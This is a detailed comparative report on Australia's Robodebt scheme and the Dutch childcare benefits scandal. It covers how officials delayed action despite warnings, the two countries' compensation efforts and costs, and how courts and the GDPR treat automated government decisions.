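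The promised budget savings best explain the delay. DHS needed averaging to achieve them, so a truthful submission would have put the whole measure at risk. According to the Royal Commission, this was why Campbell stayed silent about the submission, though the NACC did not find her conduct corrupt. By December 2016 the government had counted further savings from the programme towards its plan for a balanced budget. Stopping would then have left a gap in the budget and raised the question of refunds. Holmes found that staff under pressure to meet the targets never had the option of stopping.

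The evidence that budget pressure explains the delay is partly circumstantial, since few officials wrote down that they were ignoring the law to save money. Budget pressure is also common, and most savings measures do not end in a scandal. Here it made the legal advice unwelcome. Officials weakened that advice by falsely telling DSS, and later the Ombudsman, that DHS had changed its plans to deal with the problem. After that, officials needed only to leave a draft unfinished or a ruling unappealed to keep the scheme going.

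The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion up to 2021–22, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved only A$406 million. The Commission put the cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme at A$971 million, for a net loss of about A$565 million.

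## Why the Dutch government was slow to see the harm

Australian officials protected Robodebt partly by hiding advice that it was unlawful. Dutch officials had less need to hide anything, because the Council of State accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Warnings about the harm to parents reached officials, ministers and MPs over several years, but each could expect someone else to act on them. *Ongekend onrecht* (*Unprecedented Injustice*, 2020) gives the fullest account. It is the report of a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, which questioned ministers and senior officials under oath.

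### Warnings before 2017

In 2009 the Benefits office asked the state's lawyer whether it could withdraw the whole benefit when a parent had not paid her share of the costs. He advised that the office could set a lower benefit, had to assess each case individually, and had some room to award benefit proportionally. He thought the strict reading, under which the parent lost the whole benefit, was at most arguable. The office adopted it anyway because it saw these parents as fraudsters, and then sought the courts' confirmation.

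Once the Council of State had ruled in its favour, the office cited those rulings as the reason it could not be more lenient. In 2012 Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) for finance, wanted parents who had used a childcare agency called De Appelbloesem to pay only the contribution they had missed. After the Council of State upheld a demand for full repayment in another case that December, his officials told him that the law left no alternative, and he gave way.

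His successor, Eric Wiebes, came about as close to changing the rule. In late 2014 officials warned him that it could cause parents serious financial trouble, and proposed collecting only the unpaid contribution. The Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for childcare policy, so its officials had to agree. Wiebes supported the proposal and offered to speak to the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, if they did not. They were unwilling, but nobody reminded Wiebes of his offer and he forgot it.

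Asscher had also received warnings. In August 2013 his officials told him that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had responded to advertisements for "free childcare" without knowing that the rules forbade it. Victims of the Appelbloesem case wrote to him that December and again in June 2014. When he discussed the large repayments with MPs in September 2014, he referred the MPs to the state secretary for finance.

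Officials presented these cases as fraud at a time when the cabinet wanted to be tough on fraud. In 2013 the office received €25 million a year for extra checks, on condition that it saved the same amount by preventing unjustified payments. Its managers worked to this target until 2019. Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a cabinet committee on fraud. In late 2013 the committee wrote to parliament that deliberate fraud differed from honest mistakes and that the government's response should be proportionate. By then the office's crackdown was well under way, and the committee never discussed it specifically.

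Senior tax officials knew that group investigations would catch innocent parents. In 2015 they made a note to involve politicians in the "dilemma" of the 80/20 assumption, under which one parent in five was innocent. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. Wiebes could not remember anyone raising it with him.

### Objections and a win in court

A parent who disagreed with a decision first had to object to the office that had made it. Objections should have been the quickest way to discover mistakes, but the people who handled them were not independent enough of those who had made the decisions, and some CAF 11 parents waited more than two years for an answer. Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP, told the Tweede Kamer that these parents did not learn which papers were missing while they waited.

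The office had treated these parents as suspects even though its anti-fraud team, after consulting fraud investigators and prosecutors, had concluded that their childcare agency was not committing fraud. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the office had stopped their payments unlawfully. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, then went to two meetings expecting to discuss a settlement, but officials asked her for more evidence, and asked again in a letter of 8 May. She suspended the talks and contacted Omtzigt. By her account, the office did not carry out the ruling until December 2019.

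### The Palmen memo

By then, one of the office's own lawyers had made much the same criticism. In November 2016 its management team had asked Sandra Palmen, the new coordinator for legal quality, to look into CAF 11. She submitted her memo on 13 March 2017, five days after the ruling.

Palmen concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly. It had stopped benefits for about 300 people on the wrong legal basis, left objections untouched for two years and repeatedly asked for evidence. She found no working instructions for such an investigation. She advised the office to uphold the lawyer's complaint and compensate the parents, possibly through a settlement, and urged management to rethink its procedures.

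The management team met the next day but, according to its director, Blankestijn, did not discuss the substance of the memo. The team decided to examine each family's case individually, which Palmen said was contrary to her advice. Individual review had some merit, since some parents might not have been entitled to all the money. But the office had made the same unlawful decision about the whole group, and it was now asking the parents to prove their claims again with records several years old.

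The memo should have gone into the archive with the minutes of the meeting, but an official had sent an email saying not to archive it. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021) traced who had received the memo. The government later told parliament that the report did not show that the official had acted on instructions.

A colleague circulated the memo again on 4 June 2019, and officials mentioned it in a factsheet for the state secretary the next day. The new set they sent him two days later omitted the reference, along with a line about the instructions to staff who checked the CAF 11 parents' evidence: "We had to find something." The committee could not establish who had removed the reference. Officials did not give the memo to the outside committee that was about to decide how to compensate the parents. MPs received an incomplete version in October 2020, after Omtzigt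 asked for it. They received the full text that December, after the inquiry had read the missing advice aloud at a hearing.

Van Huffelen (2021), the state secretary then responsible for benefits, deeply regretted that the office had not acted on the memo in 2017. She agreed that following Palmen's advice would have spared people much suffering. In late 2024 Palmen became the state secretary in charge of repairing the harm from the affair.

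### The Ombudsman's report

The National Ombudsman made the case public on 9 August 2017. In *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017), van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder reported that 232 families had lost their benefit and that almost all of them had to repay what they had received for 2012, 2013 and 2014. The families could not apply again from September 2014. The report recommended that the office apologise, offer the parents some compensation, tell people in future which documents were missing, and reconsider the objections it had rejected.

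Wiebes said he first learned of the case that day. He thought his officials' proposed public response was too one-sided an admission of guilt. The following month they sent him a note on the legal consequences of apologising, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017). Wiebes replied that he did not object to an apology, but "we should not be too humble" and should explain why the office had acted as it did.

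A week later Wiebes told Omtzigt, in reply to a written question, that there was no sign the abrupt stop had caused parents unnecessary harm. The Ombudsman had described that harm in detail less than six weeks earlier. At the inquiry Wiebes called his answer incomprehensible and "idiotic".

Menno Snel took over from Wiebes in October 2017. He agreed to his officials' advice to apologise only to parents who turned out to have been entitled to the benefit, and to leave compensation to individual claims. Blankestijn left Palmen's memo out of the briefings to Wiebes and Snel because he thought the office was already doing what the Ombudsman recommended. In October 2018 Snel offered parents €500 for every half-year that their objection had taken beyond two years. He thought the amount was small, but did not ask his staff to look for another way to pay more.

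Wiebes, Snel and the head of the Tax Administration all regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case that the office had since dealt with. Their officials had told them that the office had abolished group stops in 2016. That should have made them suspicious, since it implied that the office had used group stops beyond CAF 11, but none of them asked how many other groups there had been.

The Ministry of Social Affairs missed the same opportunity. Its director for childcare, Van Tuyll, was shocked by the Ombudsman's report but did not raise it with her state secretary, Tamara van Ark. Van Tuyll first spoke to the director of the Benefits office in March 2018, after two years in her job. Since 2014 her ministry had concentrated on a plan to pay childcare providers directly, which might have prevented many debts. Van Ark dropped the plan in April 2018 after Snel assured her that the Tax Administration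 could reduce repayments within the existing system. She said she had not known about the all-or-nothing rule at the time.

### MPs and journalists force the issue

One MP told the Tweede Kamer that the government had apologised only after five years, six sets of parliamentary questions, reports by two ombudsmen and a cancelled debate. On 21 March 2019 Snel promised MPs that the government's audit service would investigate other CAF cases and that he would meet the parents. He acknowledged that he had needed pressure from parliament to do so.

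On 28 May 2019, reporters from the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws asked the finance ministry the decisive questions: what evidence there had been against the CAF 11 agency, and when the office had received it. To answer them, officials compiled a chronology. It showed that the Tax Administration had wrongly claimed that the municipal health service reported problems at the agency in 2013, and that parliament had received incorrect information about this. Trouw and RTL reported the next day that the Tax Administration had used fake evidence.

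On 4 June the head of the Tax Administration concluded that the parents were right, and Snel agreed. Until then both had believed that the office had good reason to stop the payments, though it had handled the case badly. Officials could have compiled the chronology of the case two years earlier, during the Ombudsman's investigation.

Renske Leijten, a Socialist Party MP, pursued the affair alongside Omtzigt. Her party collected complaints from parents and gave Snel a dossier of them in August 2019. Several concerned the label of "intent or gross negligence", which barred parents from an affordable payment plan. After further questions from parliament, Snel received a detailed explanation of the label in late October and wrote that it sent shivers down his spine.

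The office used the size of a debt to decide whose conduct to examine. The threshold was €1,500 a year until mid-2016 and €10,000 after that. The government later checked a sample of cases and found the label unjustified by current standards in 94 per cent of them.

### Waiting for Donner

Snel did not compensate the CAF 11 parents straight away. On 6 June 2019 his officials worked out a settlement that would have given each family its benefit, interest, legal costs and €5,000 in damages. The week before, Snel had announced an outside committee led by Piet Hein Donner, a former vice-president of the Council of State, and the state's lawyer advised him to wait for it. The lawyer feared that a settlement would set a precedent, because other parents might have been through the same thing.

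The delay also had a reasonable purpose. Parents and MPs had little cause to trust a settlement designed by the Tax Administration, and colleagues warned Snel that people might see one as an attempt to buy the parents' silence. But the ministry already accepted that it had wronged these families, so it could have made them a first payment before deciding who else qualified.

On 14 November, the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen published its interim advice, *Omzien in verwondering* ("Looking back in amazement"), which found "institutional bias" in the CAF 11 case. The final advice, *Omzien in verwondering 2*, explains that the parents were victims less of the sudden stop of their benefits than of the biased way officials then assessed their claims. This undermined the ministry's old defence that only the procedure had gone wrong. Nearly all the CAF 11 parents had received compensation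 by Christmas.

CAF 11 was one of about 170 CAF cases, according to a speaker in the Tweede Kamer. In August 2019 the ministry knew of 8,405 parents in the other cases, of whom 4,527 had outstanding tax or benefit debts. Officials proposed not to start new enforcement against them and to postpone irreversible steps, but advised against a general pause, partly because people might take it to mean that the Tax Administration had done wrong in these cases too. Snel followed the advice until 4 November, when Omtzigt, Leijten and a third MP tabled a motion to stop collection.

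### How each institution relied on another

The Benefits office maintained that, after the Council of State's rulings, only a change in the law could end the strict approach. But it never gave its ministers a concrete proposal to change the law.

Ministers relied on the office for information, and one ministry was responsible for the policy while another carried it out. Weekers and Wiebes spoke of a "layer of clay" in the Tax Administration that stopped bad news from rising. This was true of the intent label and the Palmen memo, but it is a weaker excuse for the all-or-nothing rule, since Weekers, Wiebes and Asscher had all received warnings about its consequences.

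Parliament had wanted firm action against fraud. In 2013 Weekers told MPs that extra checks might mean honest claimants had to wait longer for their money. Tougher enforcement therefore seemed likely to do little harm, and MPs who later asked about the actual harm got incomplete or wrong answers. Judges followed the case law that they or their predecessors had established.

### What the two inquiries concluded

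In its December 2020 report, the Tweede Kamer committee found that the government had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the cabinet for harsh legislation, the finance ministry for treating benefits as a mass process, and the administrative courts for failing to protect individuals. It called the social affairs ministry's performance far below standard. Weekers, Wiebes, Asscher and Rutte had helped start the tough approach to fraud, though the committee accepted that ministers had not known everything the office was doing.

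It found that MPs had repeatedly received late, incomplete and incorrect information, and that in several instances the desired legal or political outcome had determined what the government released. Ministers also refused to share documents written for internal discussion, under a policy that civil servants called the "Rutte doctrine". Rutte defended the policy by saying that officials need to exchange views freely before a decision. That is a fair reason to protect an official's opinion about a future policy, but the most important passages of Palmen's memo were legal advice about what the office had already done.

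Even the inquiry committee had trouble getting documents. The government sent parliament a memo from February 2016 the day after the committee's last public hearing. In it, officials proposed giving the intent label, without any check, to every parent who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, so that the office could quickly clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. The committee could not establish before it reported whether the office had done so.

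The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 and sent parliament its response the same day, in Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021). It called the affair a "black page" in the history of Dutch government (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2024). Ministers lost little time in office by resigning, because an election was due that March, and Rutte went on to lead the next cabinet. Four days after the resignation, Omtzigt and Van Dam asked for a state commission on the rule of law in *Motie van de leden Omtzigt en Van Dam* (2021), because the findings concerned all three branches of the state.

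The finance ministry's criminal complaint against the Tax Administration led to no trials. The ministry filed it with the public prosecutor in May 2020 over possible discrimination and extortion, which in Dutch law includes officials knowingly demanding money that a person does not owe. In January 2021 prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. They saw no sign that individual officials had committed these offences, and the Tax Administration, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution.

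The second inquiry looked beyond the decisions of ministers and senior officials between 2013 and 2019 to fraud policy across social security and benefits. Its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), traced much of the misery to wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending legislation. According to a summary of the report in a speech published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), checks and balances had not worked, officials had not picked up the warnings, and the state had violated people's basic rights. An MP who asked the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid why the cabinet was taking so long to respond cited the inquiry's conclusion that another benefits scandal could happen tomorrow.

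### Would better information have stopped it earlier?

Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, once on the same day as the Council of State's CAF 11 ruling, but DHS applied each decision only to the person who had appealed. The Dutch ruling condemned the way the office had stopped payments but left the all-or-nothing rule mostly in place. Dutch officials could therefore defend the rule in good faith for longer, and parents had less to gain from going to court.

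Better information would probably have brought the CAF 11 parents redress about two years sooner. By August 2017 the office had the court's ruling, Palmen's analysis and the Ombudsman's report. If officials had also checked the original evidence against the agency, Snel could have learned in his first weeks what he learned in June 2019. Better information might also have ended the use of the intent label earlier, because Snel suspended it soon after he understood how it worked.

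Information alone seems less likely to have ended the all-or-nothing rule. Two state secretaries had doubted the rule since 2012, although nobody had told them how many parents it affected. Even with that number, they would have needed the other ministry's agreement to change the rule and an answer to the Council of State's case law. In the summer of 2019 Snel knew about the rule, the treatment of the CAF 11 parents and the thousands of people in similar investigations, but collection from many of them continued for months.

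## What the decisions did to people and what undoing them has taken

By the end of 2019, DHS had stopped raising debts solely from averaged wages, and the Council of State had abandoned the all-or-nothing rule. By then, many people had repaid money they did not owe. The Australian government could return it fairly easily because it could tell from its files which debts rested on averaging. Dutch officials had to decide each family's case individually and were still doing so in late 2026. Both governments found it much harder to compensate people for what the demands had done to their lives.

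### Debt, distress and suicide in Australia

The Royal Commission called the ill effects of Robodebt "varied, extensive, devastating and continuing", in a passage Prime Minister Albanese read out the day the report was released (*Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). People took out loans, used credit cards or ran down their retirement savings to repay the debts, according to ACS's *crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

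A refund repairs only part of the harm. Someone who put a $2,000 debt on a credit card at 20 per cent interest, and could afford only the interest, would have paid the bank $800 after two years. The refund would not cover that $800.

The BBC reported in *Robodebt* that the Commission knew of at least three suicides resulting from the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Jennifer Miller and Kath Madgwick gave evidence about their sons, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who had died after receiving Robodebt notices. The third death appears to have followed a 2017 letter about a discrepancy. Recipients could easily take such a letter for an accusation, so the harm could begin before DHS had calculated anything.

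DHS had known since September 2015 that Cauzzo had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. Staff should have put a marker on his record identifying him as vulnerable. After his death, Alan Tudge, the human services minister, asked for an investigation, and DHS responded with a superficial check of whether its staff had followed procedure. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Royal Commission's findings, an exchange between two senior officials, Kathryn Campbell and Malisa Golightly, showed that their main concern was to distance the death from the automated system and "work on a narrative".

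Osborne reported in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that the deaths led to some reviews of individual cases, but that neither department reviewed the scheme as a whole. Kath Madgwick told the Commission that she eventually contacted a journalist because "nobody was listening". Taren Preston, a former DHS social worker, testified that senior executives had dismissed her concerns about problems with the calculations and the distress they caused, according to the Shepparton News. The Commission recommended more social workers. It also wanted the markers for vulnerable people to stop expiring automatically, so that staff would have to speak to a person before removing their marker.

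Testimony and departmental records can establish what happened to particular people and who knew about it, but not how common serious harm was. The people who came forward had a strong reason to do so, and some of those worst affected may have been the least able to come forward. Counting the deaths attributable to Robodebt would be harder still. Researchers could match death records to the list of debts, but people on income support often had other serious troubles, so a fair comparison would need similar recipients who had never received a Robodebt letter.

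The Senate Community Affairs Committee found that Robodebt had made many people less willing to trust or deal with government services. This also complicated compensation, since some of it would go only to people who came forward to claim it.

### Cancelling the averaged debts

According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Officials only had to establish how DHS had calculated each debt, which was recorded in DHS's files. Recipients did not need to find payslips or show that they had reported their earnings correctly. The government refunded roughly A$750 million and gave up about A$1 billion that it had not yet collected.

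The rule could leave people worse off for having cooperated. If Ms C, the student with several casual jobs, had ignored DHS's letters, the government would have cancelled her entire averaged debt of $4,386.09. Because she sent in payslips, DHS reduced the debt to $507.55. That smaller debt no longer seems to have been based on averaging, so she would still have owed it. About 202,000 people in the class action had debts of this kind.

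Cancelling the averaged debts also let some people keep money they had really been overpaid. The government could have identified them by recalculating each debt, but it would have had to ask for payslips again, some of them now ten years old. It would probably have spent a great deal to recover modest sums, and wronged some of the same people a second time.

### Two settlements

The refunds covered what people had paid. The class action settlement of 2020–21 added A$112 million, which Shorten described as interest. Before legal costs, this averaged about $284 for each of the roughly 394,000 people who had paid money they did not owe. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* reports that 54 per cent received less than $300, and one in four received less than $50.

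Those amounts roughly equal the interest on the money recovered. Two years' interest at 5 per cent on the average recovered sum of $1,970 is about $200. The payments therefore include very little for distress, or for the cost of a loan taken out to pay the debt. LSJ reported that a small sum set aside for administration remained unspent, and that there was a proposal to spend it on free legal services for social security recipients.

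The Royal Commission considered recommending a general compensation scheme but concluded that it was not feasible because people had suffered such different harms. Its findings nevertheless led to more compensation. When the parties settled in 2020, they did not have the evidence the Commission later uncovered, including evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigations. Gordon Legal, the law firm that led the class action, appealed, seeking a larger sum.

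Justice Jonathan Beach approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million. The full settlement of A$548.5 million also includes up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for other expenses. Beach called the scheme a "fiasco" and criticised officials who had been shielded from the consequences of their actions.

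The average payment will be $3,800, although individual amounts may vary widely. This settlement is a more serious attempt to compensate people for harm than the first, but it reaches far fewer of them. Even if every claimant had an averaged debt, claimants would make up only 29 per cent of the 433,000 people with such debts. Some of the others may have lost nothing beyond the money they got back. Others may have moved house or decided not to deal with any more letters about Robodebt.

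The payments should arrive before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament first had to make sure that they would not reduce claimants' benefits. Many claimants still receive income support, and a payment of $3,800 could have counted as income. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that MPs received the bill on 10 September and that the Senate passed it a week later. The new law exempts the payments from both tax and income tests.

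One dispute over the money remained in August, when the company that had financed the class action went to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

### What Robodebt cost the government

The Royal Commission calculated the scheme's net cost in 2023, three years before the second settlement. The table adds the settlement to its figures.

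| Item | A$ million |
| --- | --- |
| Savings the government had budgeted for, up to 2021–22 | 4,770 |
| Savings the Commission thought it had achieved | 406 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost in 2023 | 565 |
| Second settlement, at most | 548.5 |
| Net cost including the second settlement | about 1,114 |

DHS had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. It had removed caseworkers to save money, but its online system worked so badly that it had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency staff to answer enquiries.

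SBS puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, which suggests that SBS counted the debts as money the government lost. But the government collected less than half of that money and had no right to what it did collect. The lower figure of A$1.1 billion is a better measure of the cost to taxpayers, though it leaves out the costs to everyone else, which the Commission considered real but did not try to measure.

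### Why the Dutch government had to judge each family

A search of the Dutch files could identify parents whose benefit the office had cut to zero, but it could not show whether the cut was wrong. The payment system could have the same entry for a parent who was a few hundred euros short and one who had used no childcare at all.

Much of the harm also came from outside the original decision, such as from unanswered objections and refused payment plans. Because the office had lost some of the evidence parents sent, a missing invoice did not prove that a parent had failed to provide one. Officials therefore had to reconstruct how the office had treated each family using the office's own incomplete records.

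In December 2020, days after the parliamentary inquiry reported, the Dutch government promised €30,000 to every parent whom officials identified as a victim in a light first check. Parents with larger losses could receive more after a fuller assessment. The flat payment meant families did not have to prove every loss before they got any help.

A flat sum of €30,000 cannot fit every case. The office had asked one father to repay roughly €8,300 because he was €296 short. If he qualified, he would receive more than three times that amount. The same sum might be too little for a family that had repaid several years of benefit and lost its home as a result.

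The government also set up a scheme to deal with victims' debts. Officials had finished nearly all the full assessments and debt applications by the end of 2025, according to the finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (1848.nl, 2026). Claims for further damage, such as health problems caused by the affair, remained.

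### Did the government recognise too many victims?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, each of whom had received €30,000 or more. The figure came from seven people closely involved in assessing the parents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC had also seen internal emails and memos in which staff warned about the problem. Senior officials and the responsible politicians ignored the warnings, which contributed to delays for people the government really had harmed.

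At €30,000 each, payments to 20,000 people come to at least €600 million. The ministry did not expressly dispute the finding, but replied that nobody could reach a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file. The cabinet has no plans to recover the money or to find out how much it wrongly paid. Parents who were not victims can also still claim compensation for further damage.

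The ministry has a point about the exact number, because it is an estimate by seven insiders who may share the same strict view of who counts as a victim. But the ministry could get a reasonable figure without reopening every file. A random sample of 400 would give the share of wrong recognitions to within about five percentage points, provided the reviewers agreed on what made someone a victim. The Benefits office had already sampled files to study the risk classification model's cases, and a similar study here could begin with a guarantee that no parent would lose money because of it.

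If NRC's figure is right, many more people have been recognised as victims than the office harmed, and any study that uses the official list would include thousands of unaffected families.

The decision not to reclaim the money is easier to defend. Most of these parents presumably applied because they believed they qualified, and the government told them they did. To reclaim the money, the Tax Administration would have to demand €30,000 years later from people who had probably spent it, using old files it had assessed badly.

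The underlying problem is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Suppose 1,000 parents apply and the office harmed 600 of them. The percentages behind this table are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Result | Light check | Strict check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmed parents who receive €30,000 | 570 | 420 |
| Harmed parents whom officials turn away | 30 | 180 |
| Unharmed parents who receive €30,000 | 200 | 20 |
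| Money paid to unharmed parents | €6 million | €0.6 million |

Compared with the light check, the strict check saves €5.4 million in payments to unharmed parents but turns away 150 more parents who deserved compensation. Most of those 150 would be people with poor records, which were often the reason they had lost the benefit. The government therefore had good reason to choose the light check.

Parents recognised as victims can apply for further compensation, so a lenient first check also lengthens the queue for the next stage. A family with a large and complicated loss may have to wait behind people who lost nothing. A smaller flat payment might have reduced the problem by attracting fewer doubtful applications and costing less when officials got one wrong, but it would also have given less immediate relief to families in serious trouble.

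### Two routes for further damage

Parents can claim compensation for further damage in two ways. The ministry runs MijnHerstel ("My Recovery"), an online service that opened in the winter of 2025–26, where parents list the damage for which they think they are owed money. Parents can also go to Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. They tell their story to a "listening writer", and the foundation uses the written account to work out an amount.

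The two routes apply the same principles, but MijnHerstel is much faster. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that parents can start MijnHerstel immediately and may get an offer after a month, while SGH takes three months. In some regions parents also have to wait before SGH begins. Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), cite a newspaper report that this wait had reached 180 days. If the three months start only after that wait, the whole process takes about nine months.

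Even so, four out of five parents choose SGH. The ministry had hoped more would use its own service, MijnHerstel. One likely reason they don't is that there they have to put together a claim and submit it to the government, which is what went so badly for them the first time. At SGH they can explain what happened to someone whose job is to listen. These conversations take time, and by October 2026 the foundation did not have enough writers.

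In September, SGH was completing about 300 cases a month. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary for the recovery operation, told parliament that SGH needed to complete at least 675 a month for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. She appointed a task force to speed up the work and warned that further delay would be disastrous, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). There was also concern about 1,000 people whose cases had not moved since they registered with SGH.

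At 675 cases a month, SGH would complete about 10,100 from October 2026 to December 2027. If that is roughly the number left, it would need until the middle of 2029 at its September pace of 300 a month. Palmen told MPs in October that each year of delay would cost about €200 million, so the extra 18 months or so would add around €300 million.

Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government was by then expected to miss its target. MPs from several parties complained that Palmen had no concrete plan. One suggested sorting parents into categories, and another wanted simple cases dealt with first. Palmen replied that this was already happening, and asked people watching the debate to volunteer to help SGH. Some parents have begun claiming penalty payments from the government because it missed its deadlines.

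Palmen, whose 2017 memo urged compensation for the CAF 11 parents, now runs an operation in which settling quickly has become much harder. Her task force may change the working methods, and she warned that parents and their lawyers would then have to do more. As before, officials can decide faster if parents organise the evidence, but many of these parents are worn out by years of doing that.

Besides the money from the flat payment and the damage routes, parents can get practical support from municipalities, for instance with housing and debts. In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to amend the law on the recovery operation (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). The bill would specify the steps that municipalities and parents must take, the deadlines and the help available, and give parents who have moved abroad the same conditions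 as parents in the Netherlands. The support would continue until at least 2030, more than two years after the target date for the financial compensation.

### Children placed outside the home

One painful dispute is over whether the debts led authorities to remove children from affected families. A large debt can leave a family without heating, food or a home and strain the parents severely. This plausibly led to some removals, but families in financial trouble are also more likely to face child protection measures for other reasons.

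In a study published in 2022, Statistics Netherlands tried to separate the effects of the affair from those of problems that families already had. It compared recognised victims with families that were not victims but were otherwise similar, for instance in income and household composition. It did not find that the affair made victims more likely to face child protection measures. This is better evidence than a simple count of placements, which would include those that resulted from earlier problems.

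However, the comparison can match families only on characteristics in official records, and two mothers with the same income may differ greatly in how much help they can get from relatives. It also depends on the official list of victims. If NRC is right that many people on the list were not harmed, including them would hide part of any effect. For example, if half the families in the study were unaffected, a real increase in placements among the other half would look about half as large.

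An average also can't rule out that a particular family lost its children because of the affair. Someone has to read the family's file to see whether debts caused by the Tax Administration influenced the decision. The government had promised to have all the placement files reassessed. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (September 2026) reported that this would not happen for the time being, and that parents and children were calling on the state secretary to keep the promise. One couple in the report had recently got their two daughters, aged 12 and 13, back from foster care.

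## When an automated output counts as a decision, and what the law now requires

People can usually appeal only against a decision, and someone has to be responsible for that decision. Whether the law counts an OCI debt notice or a Dutch risk score as a decision affects who can challenge it and which safeguards apply.

### Australia's rule for computer programs

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the department responsible for social security to use computer programs to make decisions. The law then treats the program's decision as the department head's own. Australian statutes often do this. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises agencies on drafting laws, explains that an automated system needs express legal authority to make a decision under legislation. The law must also name someone with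 ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or a senior official.

The rule prevents an agency from claiming that nobody made the decision, but it does not make the decision lawful. A debt based only on income averaging lacked evidence, whether the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) or an officer raised it.

Where no such rule applies, the answer can be different. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered information into a template, and the computer produced a letter stating that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid it. The tax office later demanded more interest and argued that it had never decided to waive any.

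Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The officer had not concluded that Pintarich should be let off the interest, so the letter was not a decision to waive it. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the law had to account for automated systems that produce outcomes without a human mental process behind each one.

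The majority had reason to be cautious, because a typing error should not automatically bind the government to give up a large tax debt. But the ruling leaves the citizen with the risk of the agency's mistake. Pintarich could not know what the officer was thinking and had to rely on the letter.

An output can also come too early in the process to count as a decision. Carney explains that under a 1990 High Court ruling, *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond*, a reviewable decision generally has to be final and have a practical effect. During Robodebt, DHS exploited a similar requirement by delaying or refusing to make the formal decision that people needed before they could go to the tribunal, so they had to keep arguing with the department or give up.

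### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One exception covers decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Dutch law uses this exception to let public bodies automate decisions that they need for a legal duty or public task, as long as the decisions are not based on profiling.

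An agency may be able to avoid Article 22 by having a computer produce a score and a person sign the decision. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the woman would have had difficulty getting an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had not made a decision.

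### The tests applied to both systems

The table applies each test to a debt notice that the OCI issued without an officer's involvement, and to a Dutch risk score. The comparison is hypothetical where it applies one country's law to the other's system.

| Test | OCI debt notice | Dutch risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 6A | Yes, the department head's decision | No, the score does not settle entitlement |
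| *Pintarich*, without section 6A | No, because nobody considered the case | No |
| *Bond* | Yes, because it demands money | Probably not, because an official still has to decide |
| Article 22, read narrowly | Yes | No for the official's ruling on the benefit |
| SCHUFA | Yes | Possibly, depending on how much follows from the score |

Under *Pintarich*, the lack of human involvement in the OCI notice is a reason to deny that there was a decision, whereas under Article 22 it is a reason to give the person extra protection. Section 6A brings Australian social security law closer to the European position by ensuring that a recipient has a decision to appeal against.

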